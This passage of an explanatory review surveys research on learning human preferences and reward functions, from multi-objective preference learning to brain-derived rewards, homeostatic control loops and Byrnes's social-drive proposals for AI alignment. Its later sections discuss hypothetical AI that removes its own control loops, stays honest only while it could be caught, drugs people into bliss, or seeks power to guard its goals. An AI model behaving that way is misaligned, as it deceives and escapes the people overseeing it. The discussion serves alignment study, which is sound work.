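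Adikari and colleagues found that agents trained on pooled answers, or on the average of the separate rewards, made hardly any progress on four tasks. Their method came closest to matching an agent that knew the true rewards. It still worked adequately with 260 comparisons per teacher instead of the usual 3,900, and reasonably well when up to 15% of the answers were wrong.

However, the comparison with the simpler agents overstates the new method's advantage. The researchers scored each method by the best result that any of its learned behaviours achieved for each teacher. The new method learned six behaviours, while the simpler agents learned one each, and a single gait can't be both fast and slow. A rival program that also learned six behaviours came much closer to the new method's results. On a standard measure of how good and varied the trade-offs were, the new method clearly beat this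 rival on only one of four tasks.

In most of the tests, the teachers were programs. In a small trial with people, members of the research team acted as the two teachers, each giving 200 answers in less than half an hour. The robot trained by the teacher who liked speed learned long, bounding strides, and the other teacher's robot learned a low crouch. A program trained on both sets of answers produced a range of behaviours, including one that balanced the two.

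A designer could treat the woman when tired and the same woman when rested as two teachers. If someone recorded how tired she was when she answered, the program would learn what each teacher likes, but not how much weight each deserves. It would produce a range of compromises, and people would have to choose between them.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, removed the need for labelled data. They mixed 20 routes across a small grid, ten from a simulated traveller who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, neither of whom could enter water. Their program had to sort the routes into two groups, learn each group's preferences and work out which squares were off limits to everyone.

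The program marks a square as forbidden if nobody visits it and ruling it out makes the observed routes much more likely. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the goal and travellers use only two of them. If all three are open, the model gives each one a probability of 1/3. If the third is blocked, the model gives each of the other two a probability of 1/2, which fits the data better.

The program found the water and learned that one traveller liked grass and the other liked rocks. Its error in identifying forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume everybody wants the same thing. But recognising that the travellers had different preferences may have contributed little to the lower error. In a separate test with 50 sets of routes, the program's average error was 0.0233 when it assumed two sets of preferences and 0.0267 when it assumed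 one.

The program also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because nobody had happened to cross them. The same mistake is easy to make about people. Someone who never orders oysters may be allergic to them, dislike them or live in a town where no restaurant serves them. The program's users have to specify how many kinds of traveller there are, and it can't represent a rule that people usually follow but sometimes break.

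### When people can't compare

In most preference learning, people must choose the better option or call the options equal. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) also allows them to answer that the options are incomparable. This means giving up completeness, one of the axioms for a single reward, and learning several rewards instead.

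In their model, each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. With two objectives, let d₁ and d₂ be the first option's advantage on each. The scores are

first is better: (d₁ + d₂)/2

second is better: −(d₁ + d₂)/2

equal: α

incomparable: γ|d₁ − d₂|/√2 + β

Here α and β describe how readily a person gives the last two answers, and γ describes how sensitive she is to conflict between the objectives. β and γ had different meanings in the earlier formulas.

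Suppose that, for the woman torn between becoming a nurse and a carpenter, nursing is better by 4 for helping people and worse by 4 for making things. With α and γ at 1 and β at 0, the scores are 0, 0, 1 and about 5.7, so she says "incomparable" about 98% of the time. If nursing were better by 4 on both counts, she would choose it about 94% of the time. A program that threw out her "incomparable" answers, which Drago and colleagues say is common, would lose the evidence that she has two conflicting objectives.

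Even with unlimited answers about two objectives, the program can learn their sum but not exactly how strongly they conflict or which is which. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives produce exactly the same answers. For example, advantages of 3, 0 and −3 and advantages of about 1.7, −3.5 and 1.7 both add up to 0 and are equally spread out, so the model treats them identically.

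The program can still find the behaviour that is best for the equally weighted total. This is useful for making decisions, but it doesn't identify a person's separate values. The results are mainly mathematical proofs, illustrated with a small grid world, and they assume that the designer already knows how many objectives there are.

### Looking for the reward in the brain

A person's brain may reveal her reward function even if her behaviour doesn't. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose inferring the brain's loss and reward functions and using parts of them to make AI safer. They would leave out drives for aggression and power, and they think the right values for an AI may differ from human ones.

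Researchers have so far not identified the brain's loss functions by matching artificial networks to brain activity. Scores on a set of vision benchmarks had hardly changed in six years, even as AI improved. In a study of people listening to podcasts in English, a network trained to predict the next word matched their brain activity no better than one trained to translate German into English. The match therefore doesn't show that the brain is trained to predict words.

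Another method works backwards from dopamine. If researchers know the prediction error δ and the value of each state, they can rearrange the usual formula to find the reward:

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

When the woman turned the corner and found the open bakery, δ was 5, the street was worth 4 and the bakery 10. With γ at 0.9, r was 5 + 4 − 9 = 0, which is correct because she hadn't eaten yet. When she ate the bread, δ was 0, and r was 0 + 10 − 0 = 10.

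In a real brain, researchers would also have to estimate the values and decide which dopamine signal to use, since some signals concern movements or neutral sounds. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that a full solution would have to deal with this variety and with signals that change over time.

They also suggest combining brain recordings with inverse reinforcement learning. Most studies infer a reward from behaviour and only afterwards compare it with brain activity. Using both from the start could rule out some explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. But the standard methods work only in small, simple environments, and there is little data on the brain's built-in rewards. Experiments on people often use simple gambling games, which reveal little about why someone wants affection or looks after a child.

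Mineault and colleagues argue that the brain's reward function differs from textbook ones in several ways. Rewards come from inside the brain and have many components, including affection and social recognition. They shrink as needs are met, though not all to the same extent. A person who has drunk enough gets no reward from more water, but food can stay rewarding after a full meal, perhaps because the body can store fat. Rewards also change with age and social setting, so Mineault and colleagues say that no one can assume a single static reward function, "even for one particular person".

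A single reward function could still describe a person if it treated her age and the people she is with as part of her state, as Gershman's model does with parenthood. But researchers who measured her rewards at 20 would need to know how they would change by 40.

The programme could give the dinner app a lot of evidence about why the woman eats cake. Recordings might show, for instance, that sugar is much more rewarding to her when she is tired. This would make it less likely that she always likes cake equally and denies herself when rested. But it wouldn't settle whether the app should treat the extra reward as a reason to order the cake or as a temptation to protect her from.

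### Homeostasis as a check on maximisation

Some researchers want to build AI with human-like training signals because people rarely pursue one thing without limit. In one thought experiment, an AI that makes paperclips turns everything on Earth, including people, into paperclips. Mineault and colleagues think an AI with drives like the body's would probably stop much earlier, because each paperclip would be less rewarding than the last.

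Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience, thinks people are hard to describe as maximisers of a fixed reward. Most human needs can be satisfied, and happiness and sadness also tend to return to a baseline. In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, he says he would like to put control loops around an AI, similar to those that regulate people's needs and moods, so that people could adjust its goals or limit how hard it pursues them.

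A program trained on one reward usually needs retraining when the reward changes, but animals can adapt immediately. In an experiment that Millidge cites, animals that disliked very salty water sought it out the first time they were short of salt, although they had never found it pleasant.

Millidge suggests that the brain learns a separate value for each basic reward and adds these values up, with weights that depend on current needs. An animal short of salt would give salt more weight, and its preferences would change at once. The woman comparing two cafés likewise doubled the weight on company when she became lonely. But the sum is exactly right only if behaviour stays the same. Mahajan and Seymour's example of the two juices showed how it can be wrong when behaviour changes.

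A commenter raises a related problem with combining behaviours instead of values. A driver torn between turning left and right shouldn't drive straight ahead. The commenter suggests that the brain picks one plan at random, while another participant thinks it lets the winning plan through and suppresses the others. In a separate comment, someone argues that the animals in the salt experiment probably imagined what salt would be like, in which case the result is weaker evidence about simple learning from reward. Millidge replies that the experiment fits either explanation, but that such a basic response probably doesn't need imagination.

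Limited needs also don't guarantee limited behaviour. Someone who has eaten enough today still has a reason to secure food for next year, and people have fought wars over farmland. An AI that wanted exactly 100 paperclips could keep gaining power to make sure nobody ever took one away. Millidge himself notes that many people would probably remove their own control loops if they could, so that pleasure never faded. A powerful AI might be able to remove its own control loops.

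### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes expects future AI to learn much as the human brain does, and he thinks choosing its reward function is the best opportunity to make it safe. He has therefore called for a field of research on designing reward functions, and proposes to start from the rewards that make people care about each other.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides social rewards according to whether you see someone as a friend or an enemy, and whether they are thinking about you. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to see a friend happy and unpleasant to see him suffer. Approval reward makes it pleasant when a friend thinks well of you. With enemies, these rewards are reversed, so it is pleasant to see them suffer and to provoke them. He thinks designers can and should leave the rewards involving enemies out of an AI.

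Even sympathy can have bad effects. A man who feels terrible about his friend's illness can feel better by helping, but also by avoiding the friend or persuading himself that the friend is fine. Sympathy also gives people a reason to make others happy against their will, for example by slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually prevents this, because people would be ashamed to do it.

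*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, July 2026) considers what would happen if designers gave a powerful AI both sympathy and approval rewards. An AI with only the sympathy reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. If it had the approval reward too, it might also take pride in being honest and respecting people's wishes.

He worries that the AI might not count people as beings to sympathise with, or might waste resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He also worries that it might be honest only while it could get caught, and so stop being honest once it was much more powerful than people. Or its wish to make everyone blissful might slowly win out, with the AI nudging social norms until people accepted what they would once have refused.

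Byrnes argues that pride can outlast the fear of getting caught. Some people care how they would look to a cartoon character, whom they can't deceive or brainwash. But whether an AI would develop this kind of pride depends on how it came to value honesty.

Byrnes illustrates this with two men and wine. One learns about wine because his friends admire experts. The other loves drinking it, comes to admire people who know about it, and is then proud to be like them. Byrnes fears that an AI following the first path would learn to seem honest, because that wins approval and is easier to learn than honesty. He prefers the second path. An AI that innately disliked confusion might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in telling the truth even when it was unwelcome. He would have this AI advise people on how to protect the world from dangerous AI. He says of the plan,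 "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he thinks the alternatives he knows of are worse.

The notes also describe a dilemma for any attempt to teach values from human judgements. Suppose people label an AI's actions as honest or dishonest. If the AI keeps learning from the labels, new technology may eventually create situations where the labels are wrong, and the AI will learn the wrong lesson. If it stops learning from them, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. The dinner app faces a mild version of this. If it keeps updating on the woman's orders, it may learn from habits it helped to create, and if it stops, it will keep catering to her old tastes.

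### Which wishes count

Human-like training signals wouldn't give an AI any particular person's values. According to shard theory, people's values depend on which of their experiences were rewarded. An AI wouldn't grow up in a human body or family. Byrnes accepts this and says designers can't assume the same drives would lead to the same behaviour.

A person may also reject the desires her training signals produce. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes discusses people who want sweets but wish they didn't. He suggests that approval reward is the main source of the desires people endorse, roughly those that would impress their friends and heroes, while most other rewards produce urges.

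If he is right, the woman may endorse the salad because she would be proud to tell her friends about it, while she only has an urge for the cake. This would explain why she sides with her rested self, but it doesn't show that the app should. If her friends admired extreme thinness, their approval might lead her to endorse skipping dinner, and her hunger would be a better guide to what is good for her. Both the endorsed wish and the urge come from innate rewards, so the app can't use their origin to decide which deserves more weight.

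*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors published in 2024, challenges the idea that an AI should look for a person's true preferences. The paper argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values can't be placed on a common scale. People form preferences from their reasons and values, so a record of what they chose omits why they chose it. The paper proposes that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards.

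A good human assistant can decide whether to order the woman cake without a formula for its value. If she had asked him to help her eat better, he might order salad on an evening when she was tired, but change the order if she insisted. If she had never mentioned her diet, he would probably order the cake, and he would know not to take a commission from the bakery.

This approach makes the app's task easier, because the app can ask her what she wants help with instead of guessing which of her choices were mistakes. But her answer may depend on her state when it asks, so she may give different instructions at the end of a long day than on a Sunday morning. The standards would have to specify which instruction the app should follow, and people who want protection from their urges may disagree about this with people who resent such protection.
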